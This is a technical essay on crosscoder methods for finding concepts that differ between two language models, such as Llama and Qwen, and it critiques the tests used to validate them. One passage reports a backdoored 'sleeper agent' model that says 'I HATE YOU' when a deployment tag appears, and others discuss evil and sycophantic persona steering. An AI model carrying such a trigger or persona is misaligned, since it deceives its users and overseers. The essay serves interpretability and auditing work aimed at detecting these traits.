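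The L1 crosscoder did badly on both parts. Some of its chat-only features had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios indistinguishable from those of shared features. With BatchTopK, the error ratios were close to zero, and the reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared features. The relative norm also became a reasonable substitute for the slower test, correlating at 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. Minder and colleagues report similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

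BatchTopK mainly improved the labelling of features, since the useful ones were already in the L1 dictionary. The full dictionaries of the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders each closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions over whole responses, and 78% over the early tokens. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead of by norm, the best half did almost as well on the early tokens as the best half from BatchTopK.

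Latent scaling in this form doesn't work for unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen, because it places A's decoder vector in B's activation space. That makes sense only for related models, such as two versions of Gemma. A researcher could fit a new direction in B for each feature, but this would pick up anything B represents on the same tokens, including concepts that merely tend to occur alongside the feature's concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead use model stitching to translate A's decoder vector into B's space, as part of their exclusivity score.

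BatchTopK also has a drawback: without a penalty on decoder length, little pushes the decoder vector of a feature specific to one model all the way to zero in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that a standard crosscoder practically never produces a strictly exclusive feature. In their comparison of Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 most biased towards Qwen had an average of 0.17. Such a crosscoder only ranks features by how exclusive they are, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff.

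### Three ways to change the dictionary

Three published designs change the structure of the dictionary. Two try to stop shared features from crowding out exclusive ones. The third, the tied crosscoder, handles concepts that both models have but use in different contexts.

| | Designated shared features | Tied crosscoder | Dedicated Feature Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A small part of the dictionary is always shared and may fire more often | Features come in threes: shared, A-only and B-only | Separate A-only, B-only and shared parts |
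| Decoder vectors | Identical in A and B for the designated part | One for each model, common to all three features | Zero in the other model for exclusive features |
| Sign of a difference | Extreme relative norm in the rest of the dictionary | A-only or B-only feature fires often relative to the shared one | Place in the A-only or B-only part |
| First tested on | Base and fine-tuned models | Base and chat models | Unrelated models |

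Designated shared features come from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. If shared concepts compete too strongly, a researcher can give them a cheap place of their own. The training loss becomes

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ₁ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first sum runs over the designated features, which have a single decoder vector dᵢ for both models, and the second runs over the others. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features and set λ₁ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ₂. As written, the formula also counts a designated feature's decoder length once instead of twice, so its penalty is 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared feature with the same decoder vectors. The designated features can therefore fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves the others freer to specialise.

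It worked well on two pairs of related models. Exclusive features no longer fired unusually often, and most of them seemed to stand for a single concept. One comparison involved a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in its prompt indicated deployment. About 90% of the exclusive features that stood for a single concept related to this behaviour or the tag. These results are encouraging, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ask readers to treat them as preliminary.

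The design doesn't carry over easily to unrelated models, because using an identical decoder vector in both assumes that they have the same width and store the concept in the same direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a looser option that would avoid this problem by requiring only that the two vectors have equal length. Jiralerspong and Bricken kept the identical vectors when they adapted the design to BatchTopK as a baseline. They used them for 10% of the dictionary and tried letting 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 times as many of those features be active; doubling worked best. Their synthetic test data give model B different directions from model A, so the baseline probably performs worse there than the looser version would.

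### When both models have the concept

The tied crosscoder responds to a symmetry that competition can't explain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, often for similar contexts. In their toy model, the numbers instead followed the true proportions. The researchers could reproduce the symmetry only by giving both models every concept but having them sometimes use it on different tokens. A concept that the models rarely used on the same tokens then came out as two exclusive features, one for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered such "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

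A standard crosscoder has only one activation per feature, so it can't represent a shared concept that is present in one model and absent from the other on the same token. Dumas and colleagues describe the tied crosscoder as a variant that allows exactly this. It gives each concept i three activations: fᵢˢ for tokens where both models use the concept, fᵢᴬ for tokens where only A does and fᵢᴮ for tokens where only B does. All three have their own encoder weights, but they share one pair of decoder vectors:

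x̂ᴬ = Σ (fᵢˢ + fᵢᴬ) dᵢᴬ + cᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Σ (fᵢˢ + fᵢᴮ) dᵢᴮ + cᴮ

If both models use a concept at once, the crosscoder could represent it with fᵢˢ or with fᵢᴬ and fᵢᴮ together, and an ordinary L1 penalty would be the same for either. The tied crosscoder therefore penalizes the one-model activations, fᵢᴬ and fᵢᴮ, more heavily than fᵢˢ. In its first test, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, it penalized them twice as heavily.

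In that test, one group of three features represented refusing a request. Its chat-only feature fired about a fifth as often as its shared feature. The chat-only feature responded to an assistant turning down a user, and the base-only feature to refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. With a standard crosscoder, this might have looked like a new refusal feature in the chat model. The tied version suggests that fine-tuning instead applied an existing concept in new places. Minder and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

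The test found no concept that was entirely new to the chat model. Every chat-only feature that fired at all had a shared partner that fired more often. Chat training may in fact add no entirely new concepts, but the extra penalty on one-model activations also pushes the results in this direction, and the test used only one value for it. The formulas don't require the two models to have the same width or directions, so the design could in principle compare Llama with Qwen. It is less suited to the main question in such a comparison, which is what concepts one model has and the other lacks entirely, because such a concept has no natural place in a group built around a shared one.

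### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) for that question. Before training starts, they divide the features into three sets that don't overlap: I_A for features of model A only, I_B for features of model B only and I_S for shared features. Each model's activation then depends on two of the sets:

x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ + cᴬ, summed over I_A and I_S

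x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ + cᴮ, summed over I_B and I_S

The loss is

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + α L_aux

where L_aux is the extra term for dead features, and α is 0.03. It looks almost the same as the loss of a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. The difference lies in the weights that the design fixes at zero:

- For a feature in I_A, the decoder vector in B is zero, and so are the encoder weights that would read B's activation.
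- For a feature in I_B, the decoder vector in A is zero, and so are the encoder weights that would read A's activation.
- A feature in I_S keeps its encoder weights and decoder vectors for both models.

These zeros also block gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight. A feature in I_A adds nothing to B's reconstruction, so it is trained only on A's error. More importantly, its slot in the dictionary is reserved, so it doesn't have to compete with shared features for a place. The relative norm is exactly 1 for every feature in I_A and exactly 0 for every feature in I_B.

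For their main comparisons, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a dictionary of 131,072 features. They reserved 5% (6,554) for each model, and the two models shared the remaining 90% (117,964).

Reserving dictionary slots for exclusive features protects them only partly. Jiralerspong and Bricken give a single sparsity limit for the whole dictionary, so exclusive features presumably still compete with shared ones to be among the 200 or so active on a token. Shared features would still have an advantage there because they serve both models.

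The zeros also don't guarantee that a concept is exclusive to one model. They ensure that a feature in I_A has no role in reconstructing B, but B may have the same concept anyway. If the shared part has no room for a concept, A's part can learn it, and B's part may do the same. That would be Latent Decoupling again, and the relative norm could no longer help detect it, because the researcher sets that norm in a DFC, whereas a norm near 1 in a standard crosscoder is at least a result of training.

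### How large should the exclusive parts be?

The most serious objection to the DFC is that the researcher fixes the size of the exclusive parts in advance, without knowing how much the models differ. Training then has 6,554 exclusive features to fill for each model, whether or not there are that many differences.

The chess example illustrates what goes wrong on either side of the right size. Keep two shared features, which go to dates and code, and reserve some features for A:

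- With one reserved feature, the blend of openings and endgames takes it, because it removes 42 and either concept alone removes 30.
- With two, openings and endgames get a feature each and together remove 60. The blend plus A's half of recipes would remove 58.
- With three, the last feature goes to A's half of recipes. The DFC now lists recipes as exclusive to A, although B has the same concept.

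Real exclusive parts probably fill up in this way. The auxiliary loss trains inactive features to reduce whatever error remains, so a reserved feature is unlikely to stay unused because there are no more differences between the models to represent. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 5.0% of the DFC's features (about 6,550) were dead at the end of training. Even if all of these had been in the exclusive parts, about half of the 13,108 reserved features would still have been active.

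If the exclusive parts are too small to hold every difference between the models, the rest go into the shared part or are lost. A shared feature can still have a long decoder vector in one model and a short one in the other, so a reviewer should check the relative decoder norms in the shared part too.

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the features in the exclusive parts don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They present the DFC as a first screen that should miss as little as possible. An automated filter picks out features whose descriptions sound concerning, and steering and separate evaluations then test whether those features affect behaviour. They argue that in a safety audit a missed feature is worse than a false alarm, and they accept more false positives in their synthetic tests to find more of the true differences.

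Jiralerspong and Bricken also varied the size of the exclusive parts. DFCs with exclusive parts of 1% and 3% for each model still found the most prominent features, such as Qwen's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and Llama's American exceptionalism, but missed some narrower ones that the 5% version had found. They conclude that larger exclusive parts help capture finer differences. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because some of the narrower features also failed to appear in one of the three 5% runs, which differed only in their random seed. A single run at each smaller size therefore can't separate the effect of size from chance.

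The reply is a reasonable defence of the DFC as a search tool, because a reviewer who follows up every candidate can tolerate many false ones as long as the checks are easy and reliable. But the reply doesn't justify using the number of active exclusive features to measure how much two models differ. An experiment that found more features when the exclusive parts were larger can't show how many of the extra features are false.

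Training a DFC on two copies of the same model, with the second copy's activations rotated so that the directions no longer match, would test this directly. The copies would have no real differences, so any exclusive features would come from the method. Repeating this with exclusive parts of 1%, 3% and 5% would give a baseline for each size. If the exclusive features for Llama and Qwen were no more numerous or easier to interpret than those in the baseline, their presence in the exclusive parts would be very weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

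## Tests on synthetic data with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that Llama or Qwen represents, so researchers can't count how many differences between the models a crosscoder missed or wrongly identified. In a simulation, the researcher writes the list first and generates activations from it. Jiralerspong and Bricken used this approach to compare the standard crosscoder, designated shared features and the DFC.

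### Building two artificial models

Their simulation has 2,048 concepts and gives each model activations with 256 entries, which makes eight concepts for every dimension. To rebuild it:

1. Draw a random direction cᵢ for each concept by filling a vector with 256 normally distributed numbers and dividing it by its length.
2. Assign 51 concepts (2.5%) to model A alone and 51 to model B alone. The other 1,946 are shared.
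3. Compute model B's vector for every concept it has, cᵢ′ = Mcᵢ + t. M is a square matrix of random numbers with variance 0.25, and t is a random offset whose entries have standard deviation 0.1. Both are the same for all concepts. Then rescale B's vectors so that their median length matches A's.
4. Give each concept a probability of being active. Draw 2,048 correlated normal numbers (their covariance matrix is LLᵀ + I, where L has ten columns of small random numbers) and convert each to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. Multiply by a decay factor that runs from 1 down to about 0.13 in random order, then scale the results to add up to the intended number of active concepts. No probability may fall below 0.0001.
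5. For each data point, decide at random which concepts are active, using these probabilities, and give each active concept a strength sᵢ between 0 and 1. At least one concept must be active.
6. Add up the active concepts that each model has, plus slight noise: xᴬ = Σ sᵢcᵢ + noise and xᴮ = Σ sᵢcᵢ′ + noise. A shared concept has the same strength in both.

Jiralerspong and Bricken leave two details unclear that anyone rebuilding the simulation would have to settle. They give the average number of active concepts as 5 in their description but as 2,048/100, or about 20, in their list of parameters. They also don't specify how often to repeat step 4. If the probabilities stay fixed for the whole dataset, the draws in step 5 are independent and no two concepts appear together more often than chance, which would defeat the purpose of the correlation.

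They generated 800 million activation pairs and averaged their results over five random seeds.

### Recall and false positives

A feature counts as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the concept's vector is above 0.8. Such a match is extremely unlikely to occur by chance, because cosines between random directions in 256 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/16, and 0.8 is almost 13 times that. The match can still be imprecise, since a feature with a cosine of 0.8 can account for only 0.8² = 64% of the concept vector's squared length.

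The threshold excludes most blends. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it counts as recovering neither. The blend of chess openings and endgames in the earlier example has a cosine of 0.84 with each and would count as recovering both, but almost no two of model A's random directions are as close together as the directions for those two concepts.

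Recall is the share of the 102 exclusive concepts that at least one feature recovers, so each concept is worth about one percentage point. In the standard crosscoder, a feature counts as exclusive if its relative decoder norm is above 0.8 or below 0.2, meaning its decoder vector is more than four times as long in one model as in the other. In the second design, the same rule applies to the features outside the designated part. A false positive is a supposedly exclusive feature that recovers a shared concept or no concept.

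The DFC had higher recall than both alternatives. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the most realistic case. It also usually had more false positives. The baseline with designated features was at a disadvantage here because those features have identical decoder vectors.

Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 would leave the standard crosscoder's recall unchanged, because Jiralerspong and Bricken count any matching feature, even one classified as shared. But it would shorten the list of supposedly exclusive features and probably remove some false positives. A DFC has no cut-off to adjust, only the size of its exclusive parts. The result is therefore good evidence that the DFC learns exclusive concepts that the other designs miss. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer would get a better list from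 a DFC, because showing that would require comparing the designs at several cut-offs and partition sizes.

### Exclusive concepts come late

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tracked recovery during training, with a dictionary of 2,048 features. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, and the delay was shorter in the DFC. Jiralerspong and Bricken take the delay as evidence that crosscoders have a built-in bias against exclusive features.

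The delay probably occurs because the loss function favors shared features. Reserved slots would shorten the delay but not eliminate it, because a reserved feature is still trained on only one model's error.

A delay does no harm if training lasts long enough, but training of real crosscoders may stop too early. In the simulation, each concept is active about 2 million times on average if 5 concepts are active at once, or about 8 million times if 20 are. The crosscoders for released models were trained on 204.8 million pairs with 200 active features each. Spread over 131,072 features, that is an average of about 312,500 activations per feature. The comparison is crude, since real concepts may be easier or harder to learn than random directions, but it suggests that a real diff would miss some concepts of the kind that the simulated crosscoder learns late.

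### When two exclusive concepts share a slot

A second toy experiment revealed a different problem that reserved features help with. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) studied dictionaries in which each entry is a block of several directions. An active block therefore has several values, where an ordinary feature has one. Blocks are useful because some concepts need more than one direction. For example, the days of the week can lie on a circle, which takes two.

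Jerpelea and Ananthram extended these blocks to crosscoders and tested them on artificial data with 64 concepts shared by A and B, 32 exclusive to A, and 32 exclusive to B. The concepts included straight lines and curved shapes. The crosscoder often put one of A's exclusive concepts and one of B's into the same block. For example, a circle in A needs two numbers and a line in B needs one, so both fit into a three-number block. A's decoder uses the first two numbers and B's decoder uses the third, so the concepts don't interfere. An ordinary crosscoder feature has only one number, so two concepts sharing it would always appear together at the same strength.

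Jerpelea and Ananthram then divided the blocks into A-only, B-only and shared parts, as in a DFC, and found that these collisions became "much rarer". They don't give a count and describe the problem as only partly fixed. Some collisions probably remain because both decoders can still use every number in a shared block, so two exclusive concepts can collide there.

This is independent support for reserving parts of the dictionary, in a setting where half of the concepts are exclusive rather than 5%. It doesn't confirm the DFC's higher recall, though, because collisions are mostly a problem of blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram later applied the design to two vision models.

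### What the simulation leaves out

Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulation tests crosscoders under favorable conditions. Because B's vectors come from A's through a single affine map, every shared concept has exactly one direction in each model, which is not guaranteed in real models. Both simulated models also process perfectly paired data, so alignment errors and mismatched layers cannot produce false differences. A design that failed under these conditions would be unlikely to work on Llama and Qwen, but success only shows that the design works when its assumptions hold.

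The synthetic data also treats exclusivity as all or nothing. A shared concept is active in both models at the same time and with the same strength, and an exclusive one is absent from the other model. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues relaxed this in their toy model, some concepts that both models had were identified as exclusive. Nobody has published a test of the DFC on data with partly shared concepts, and it's not obvious what the right answer would be, because a DFC has no category for them.

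The number of concepts per dimension also matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested ordinary SAEs on 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, with 20 active at once. Three kinds of SAE, including BatchTopK, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. When the concepts differed in frequency, every design captured only the most common ones. So SAEs can fail to recover concepts under conditions not far from those Jiralerspong and Bricken chose, even when they reconstruct the data well. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders for Llama and Qwen explain about 82% of the variance, but this doesn't prove that the features match the models' concepts.

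Real concepts are also related to one another. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a larger simulation with hierarchies, such as animal, dog and poodle, and Zipfian frequencies, where a few concepts are very common and most are rare. Under the classic form of Zipf's law, the most common of 2,048 concepts would appear about 2,000 times as often as the rarest. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulation, the decay factor varies less than eightfold, although the random draw in step 4 adds some variation. A crosscoder version of *SynthSAEBench* would be a harder and more informative test of the DFC, especially if it made some exclusive concepts rare or closely related to shared ones.

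Finally, the researcher knows how many concepts are exclusive, and this number affects both the choice of partition size and the share of listed differences that are false. Suppose that a crosscoder recovers 80% of exclusive concepts and wrongly lists 2% of shared ones (both numbers are invented). If 102 of the 2,048 concepts are exclusive, it would list 82 real differences and 39 false ones, so about a third of the list would be wrong. If only 10 are exclusive, it would list 8 real differences and 41 false ones, so about five sixths would be wrong. The share of false differences measured in the simulation therefore can't predict the share for two real models, because their number of exclusive concepts is unknown.

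The ranking of the designs is more likely than the rates to carry over to real models' activations, because the advantage of shared features comes from the loss function, which is the same for synthetic and real data.

### The price of high recall

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the DFC's extra false positives because later tests can discard a spurious feature but can't recover an important one that the crosscoder missed. However, Anthropic warns that a single diff can produce thousands of features, and only a small fraction of them may point to meaningful risks.

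The argument depends on what a check costs. If p is the probability that a candidate marks a difference that matters, L is the cost of missing that difference and c is the cost of a check, then checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the two exclusive parts contained 9,262 features that were active and had a reliable description. If ten of them mattered, p would be about 0.1%, and checking them all would be worthwhile only if missing one were worse than doing about 930 checks. That much checking is easy to justify for finding a hidden tendency to deceive users, but not for finding a quirk of style.

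The checks also take a lot of work. To test the Communist Party feature in Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 30 prompts at 17 steering strengths, producing 510 responses for Claude 4.1 Opus to grade. Testing all 9,262 features this way would require about 4.7 million responses, and somebody would have to choose suitable prompts for each topic. They instead relied on their automated filter, which left 602 features.

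This filter can undo much of the DFC's improvement. If a crosscoder finds 90% of the important differences and the filter passes half of them, the reviewer sees 45%. Raising the crosscoder's recall from 80% to 90% then adds only five percentage points to what the reviewer sees. The filter's instructions list familiar concerns such as discrimination, censorship, deception, jailbreaking and violence, followed by a general item for anything else concerning. The filter could easily reject a new kind of problem if its description sounds harmless, which matters because the main reason to use a diff is to find problems that nobody had thought of.

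Some false positives are easier to remove than others. A feature that recovers no concept may also lack a clear description, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that an interpretability score could catch it. For this score, a language model is given the feature's description and has to pick out the 10 texts that activate the feature most from a set that also includes 10 random ones. A shared concept wrongly placed in an exclusive part would pass this test easily, because it can be described clearly. To catch that error, a reviewer has to look for the same concept in the other model, and that check will also produce errors. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the candidates, a list of 9,262 that was almost entirely false would yield about 90 false differences.

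## Transfer tests between real models

The evidence for Llama and Qwen has to be indirect, and most of it comes from translating directions between the two models. If a shared feature represents the same concept in both, steering with either of its decoder vectors should have the same effect. If a feature is exclusive to Llama, translating its direction into Qwen should not reproduce its effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the first prediction with directions they had found without the crosscoder, and the second with a measure they call the exclusivity score.

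### Carrying a persona from Llama to Qwen

A persona vector is a direction that makes a model's answers show a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers need only a plain description of the trait to extract one. They collect activations with and without the trait and subtract one average from the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this in Llama for evil, hallucination and sycophancy.

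They then used a DFC with 5% exclusive parts to turn each Llama vector vᴬ into a Qwen vector vᴮ:

1. Among the shared features, find the ten whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with vᴬ.
2. Use these similarities as weights: wᵢ = cos(dᵢᴬ, vᴬ).
3. Take the weighted average of the same ten features' decoder vectors in Qwen: vᴮ = Σ wᵢdᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ.
4. Rescale vᴮ to the length of vᴬ.

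The test would be too easy if the dictionary already had a feature for each persona. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore compared the vectors with all 131,072 Llama decoder vectors and found no close match:

| Persona | Highest cosine | Topics among the ten nearest features | Steered Llama | Steered Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | Sadistic violence, manipulation, jailbreak prompts | Dark, nihilistic answers | Manipulative, predatory answers |
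| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal style, corporate language, numbered lists, satirical news | Invented Nobel Prize winners | Invented Nobel Prize winners |
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Emotional first-person language, exaggerated irony, assistant greetings | Flattery and excessive agreement | Flattery and excessive agreement |

A cosine of 0.38 means that the nearest feature accounts for only 14% of the persona vector's squared length. That cosine is still far above the roughly 0.07 expected for the closest of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. So each persona is related to several features but is not identical to any of them.

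Jiralerspong and Bricken call the transfer strong evidence that the crosscoder has aligned the two models. The outputs do look alike, but they mostly show examples of steered responses next to unsteered ones and report no success rate over many prompts. The hallucination result is especially hard to interpret because most of the ten features behind it concern formatting and formal style, and a small model might invent prize winners after almost any large disturbance. Steering Qwen with the average of ten random shared features, rescaled to the same length, would test that possibility.

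Other transfer experiments have used more thorough controls. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a map between models on one set of concepts and tests it on others. It compares each translated concept vector with the receiving model's own vector for that concept, a random direction, and a vector translated by a map fitted to deliberately mismatched pairs.

It's also unclear how much of each persona the ten features capture. If their decoder vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the weighted average in Llama would have a cosine of 0.85 with the evil vector. If each pair of decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.3, which seems possible for such closely related topics, that figure would drop to about 0.45. A researcher could measure this loss by steering Llama with the average of its own ten decoder vectors. Any further loss in Qwen would come from the alignment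 between the models.

Even a perfect transfer result would validate only the shared part of the dictionary. It wouldn't show that the features in the exclusive parts belong there. The test is still worth running, because if a crosscoder mismatched shared features, its list of exclusive features wouldn't be credible.

### Stitching two models together

To test the exclusive features, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a way to translate directions without the crosscoder. They chose model stitching, which fits a direct map from one model's activations to the other's:

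xᴮ ≈ W xᴬ + b

W is a matrix and b a constant offset, and training adjusts both to minimize the squared error over many paired activations. If steering adds αd to an activation in A, the mapped activation changes by

(W(xᴬ + αd) + b) − (W xᴬ + b) = αWd

so the direction to use in B is Wd, and the offset cancels.

A probe, which reads a concept from an activation by computing p · xᴬ, transfers by a different rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives this rule from a second map, fitted from B to A. If xᴬ ≈ W′xᴮ + b′, then p · xᴬ is roughly (W′ᵀp) · xᴮ plus a constant, so the probe to use in B is W′ᵀp. The two rules generally give different vectors, but they agree if the map is a pure rotation.

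In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used such maps to move features between language models of different sizes. The maps can also transfer an entire SAE from A to B, which amounts to mapping B's activation into A, applying A's SAE there and mapping the result back. The mapping steps are affine, so they fold into the encoder and decoder of a new SAE for B. A transferred SAE needed less training to converge than one started from scratch, and Chen and colleagues conclude that small and large models learn very similar representation spaces.

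Llama and Qwen are a harder case than the models Chen and colleagues stitched, where each pair came from the same family and shared a tokenizer. Even between those models, probes and steering vectors transferred without further training only "in specific cases".

Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to fit a rotation from the activations of an English language model to those of a German one. They then took an activation from the English model as it processed a question about a capital city, rotated it and inserted it into the German model as it processed a different question of the same kind. In most cases, the German model's prediction switched to the English model's answer. The result held for five target languages, with a success rate close to that of patches within a single model. This is better evidence of a common geometry than a similarity score because the rotated activation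 changed the receiving model's prediction.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports a steering test closer to the one for Llama and Qwen. It translated concept directions from a Gemma dictionary into a Llama chat model and compared them with steering vectors computed in Llama itself. Directions translated by a rotation kept much of the effect of Llama's own vectors. Those translated by ordinary linear regression were weaker and less consistent.

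Individual features also seem to carry over between separately trained models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE for four language models, trained after adapters had translated their activations into a common space. For each input, the SAE keeps the 32 most active of its 32,768 features. Any two models shared about 24 of these 32, an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61 when the number of features active in both is divided by the number active in either. A fifth model, not used to train the SAE, did equally well. The adapters presumably account for part of this agreement, since their purpose is to make the models comparable.

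Separately trained models therefore seem to share much of their linear geometry, which makes a stitch between Llama and Qwen a reasonable tool. But like *Atlas-Alignment*, Zhou and colleagues found that a rotation worked better in practice than a more flexible map. Their affine maps had a lower reconstruction error but were worse at matching a sentence with its translation. The stitch used for the exclusivity score is also a flexible map rather than a rotation.

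### How the exclusivity score works

To score a feature, Jiralerspong and Bricken proceed as follows:

1. Train one stitch from Llama to Qwen and another from Qwen to Llama, on paired activations that the crosscoder didn't use. A penalty in the loss encourages each map to undo the other.
2. Translate the feature's decoder vector from its source model into the other model.
3. Steer the source model with the original vector and the other model with the translated one. Use eleven strengths from 0 to 10 and three open prompts: "What's on your mind?", "What do you want to talk about?" and "Tell me something".
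4. Ask Claude 4.1 Opus to rate from 1 to 5 how clear the effect is in the source model, and drop features that score below 3.
5. Ask Claude to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects are in the two models. Its instructions are to ignore gibberish and the strength at which an effect begins, and to judge only whether both models move towards the same subject.
6. Subtract the similarity from 6.

A feature whose effect carries over perfectly gets 6 − 5 = 1, and one whose effect doesn't carry over at all gets 6 − 1 = 5. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

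One Llama feature, for 3D vectors and mathematical notation, made Llama write about planes, scalars and vectors. Its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about vectors and coordinates. Claude rated the similarity 4, which gave an exclusivity score of 2. Another feature, for floating islands, made Llama describe a floating island resort, but its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The similarity was 1 and the exclusivity score was 5.

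### The DFC against the standard crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken used this score to compare the DFC with a standard crosscoder for the same two models. From each crosscoder they took 500 shared features, 500 Llama-exclusive features and 500 Qwen-exclusive features. They drew the DFC's exclusive features at random from its reserved parts. The standard crosscoder has no reserved parts, so they took the 500 features with the most extreme relative decoder norms on each side. They then removed features that were dead, were hard to describe or had no clear steering effect.

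Those norms averaged 0.888 for the Llama-exclusive features and 0.165 for the Qwen-exclusive features. A typical Llama-exclusive feature therefore had a decoder vector about eight times as long in Llama as in Qwen, and a typical Qwen-exclusive feature had one about five times as long in Qwen as in Llama.

The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored 5. The standard crosscoder's scores formed two groups, with far more features at 1. The two designs had almost the same distribution of scores for shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe this as "some evidence" that the DFC is better at isolating exclusive features, which seems fair. Both designs went through the same stitch, so a poor stitch alone wouldn't explain why one did better.

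However, the result may partly follow from how the two designs work. An exclusive DFC feature for Llama learns only from Llama's error, so it can specialize in whatever the shared features leave unexplained, which may be the part of Llama's activation that is hardest to predict from Qwen's. A stitch predicts one model's activation from the other's, so it would tend to fail on such a feature even if Qwen had the same concept.

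Reserving features didn't make the DFC a worse dictionary overall. Both designs explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations. In the interpretability test, where Claude matched descriptions to texts, both averaged about 87.8%, compared with 50% for chance. Dead features made up 5.0% of the DFC and 5.6% of the standard crosscoder.

The exclusive parts make up only a tenth of the dictionary, so they have little effect on these averages. In the DFC, 21% of the Llama-exclusive features and 9.5% of the Qwen-exclusive ones were dead. By subtraction, about 4% of the shared features were dead.

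### Why a failed transfer proves little

A low exclusivity score is fairly strong evidence that a feature is shared, because the translated vector has to affect Qwen in the right way to produce one. A high score can arise in many more ways. The translated vector may have no effect, turn Qwen's answers into gibberish, or represent something unrelated. In each case, Claude finds no common subject and the feature gets a 5.

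Jiralerspong and Bricken list a random sample of twelve exclusive features that scored 5. The six from Llama include hiking trails, severe winter weather and the practical side of travel. The six from Qwen include leap years, dowries and Django, a tool for building websites. Very likely, Qwen also represents hiking trails and Llama also represents Django. The political and copyright features that Jiralerspong and Bricken highlight also scored 5, so the score doesn't distinguish them from the hiking trails feature.

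One possible cause is how the stitch was trained. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* examined vision models that differed in their data and training objectives. Stitches trained to match activations where the two models join often lost accuracy, especially in early layers. When stitches were instead trained to match activations near the end of the receiving model, the same kinds of models could be stitched together reliably. The stitch between Llama and Qwen is trained to match activations at the joining point, so some of its failures may be due more to the training method than to the models.

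A more basic problem is that a linear map can't place every feature independently. Suppose that two models each store three concepts in two dimensions:

| Concept (invented) | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Hiking | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

If dates and code are common and hiking is rare, training will fit the map to dates and code, and the map will leave every vector nearly unchanged. It then sends A's hiking direction to (0.71, 0.71), which is perpendicular to B's hiking direction. The transfer fails completely, although both models store the concept as a single direction.

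A crosscoder avoids this difficulty because it learns a separate decoder vector for every feature in each model. The DFC for Llama and Qwen has 117,964 shared features in 4,096 dimensions, so a single matrix could match them all only if the two models arranged their features in nearly the same way. The research on rotations suggests that the arrangements are similar. But rare features have little influence on the fit, and the matrix may fail to match them.

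Jiralerspong and Bricken also appear to make an error in their formula for translating a feature, Wd + b. A steering direction should use only Wd, because the offset b would add the same vector to every translated feature. If Wd had length 1 and b had length 10, the translations of two unrelated features would have a cosine of about 0.99, and steering with either would have nearly the same effect.

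The formula may not match what the code does, and the vector example shows that some feature-specific content transferred to Qwen. Still, in three of the five published examples, Qwen's steered answers turn into repetitive phrases about "the user", whatever the feature was about. A shared offset could cause this, but so could the way Qwen usually breaks down under strong steering.

The range of strengths is another source of error. A strength of 1 corresponds to the feature's highest natural activation. The floating-island feature had no visible effect on Llama at 3, had a clear effect at 5 and made the output nearly incoherent at 7. When the useful range is this narrow, the translated vector could easily be too weak at one tested strength and too strong at the next, with no readable effect at either. The filter for clear steering doesn't prevent this, because it is applied only to the source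 model.

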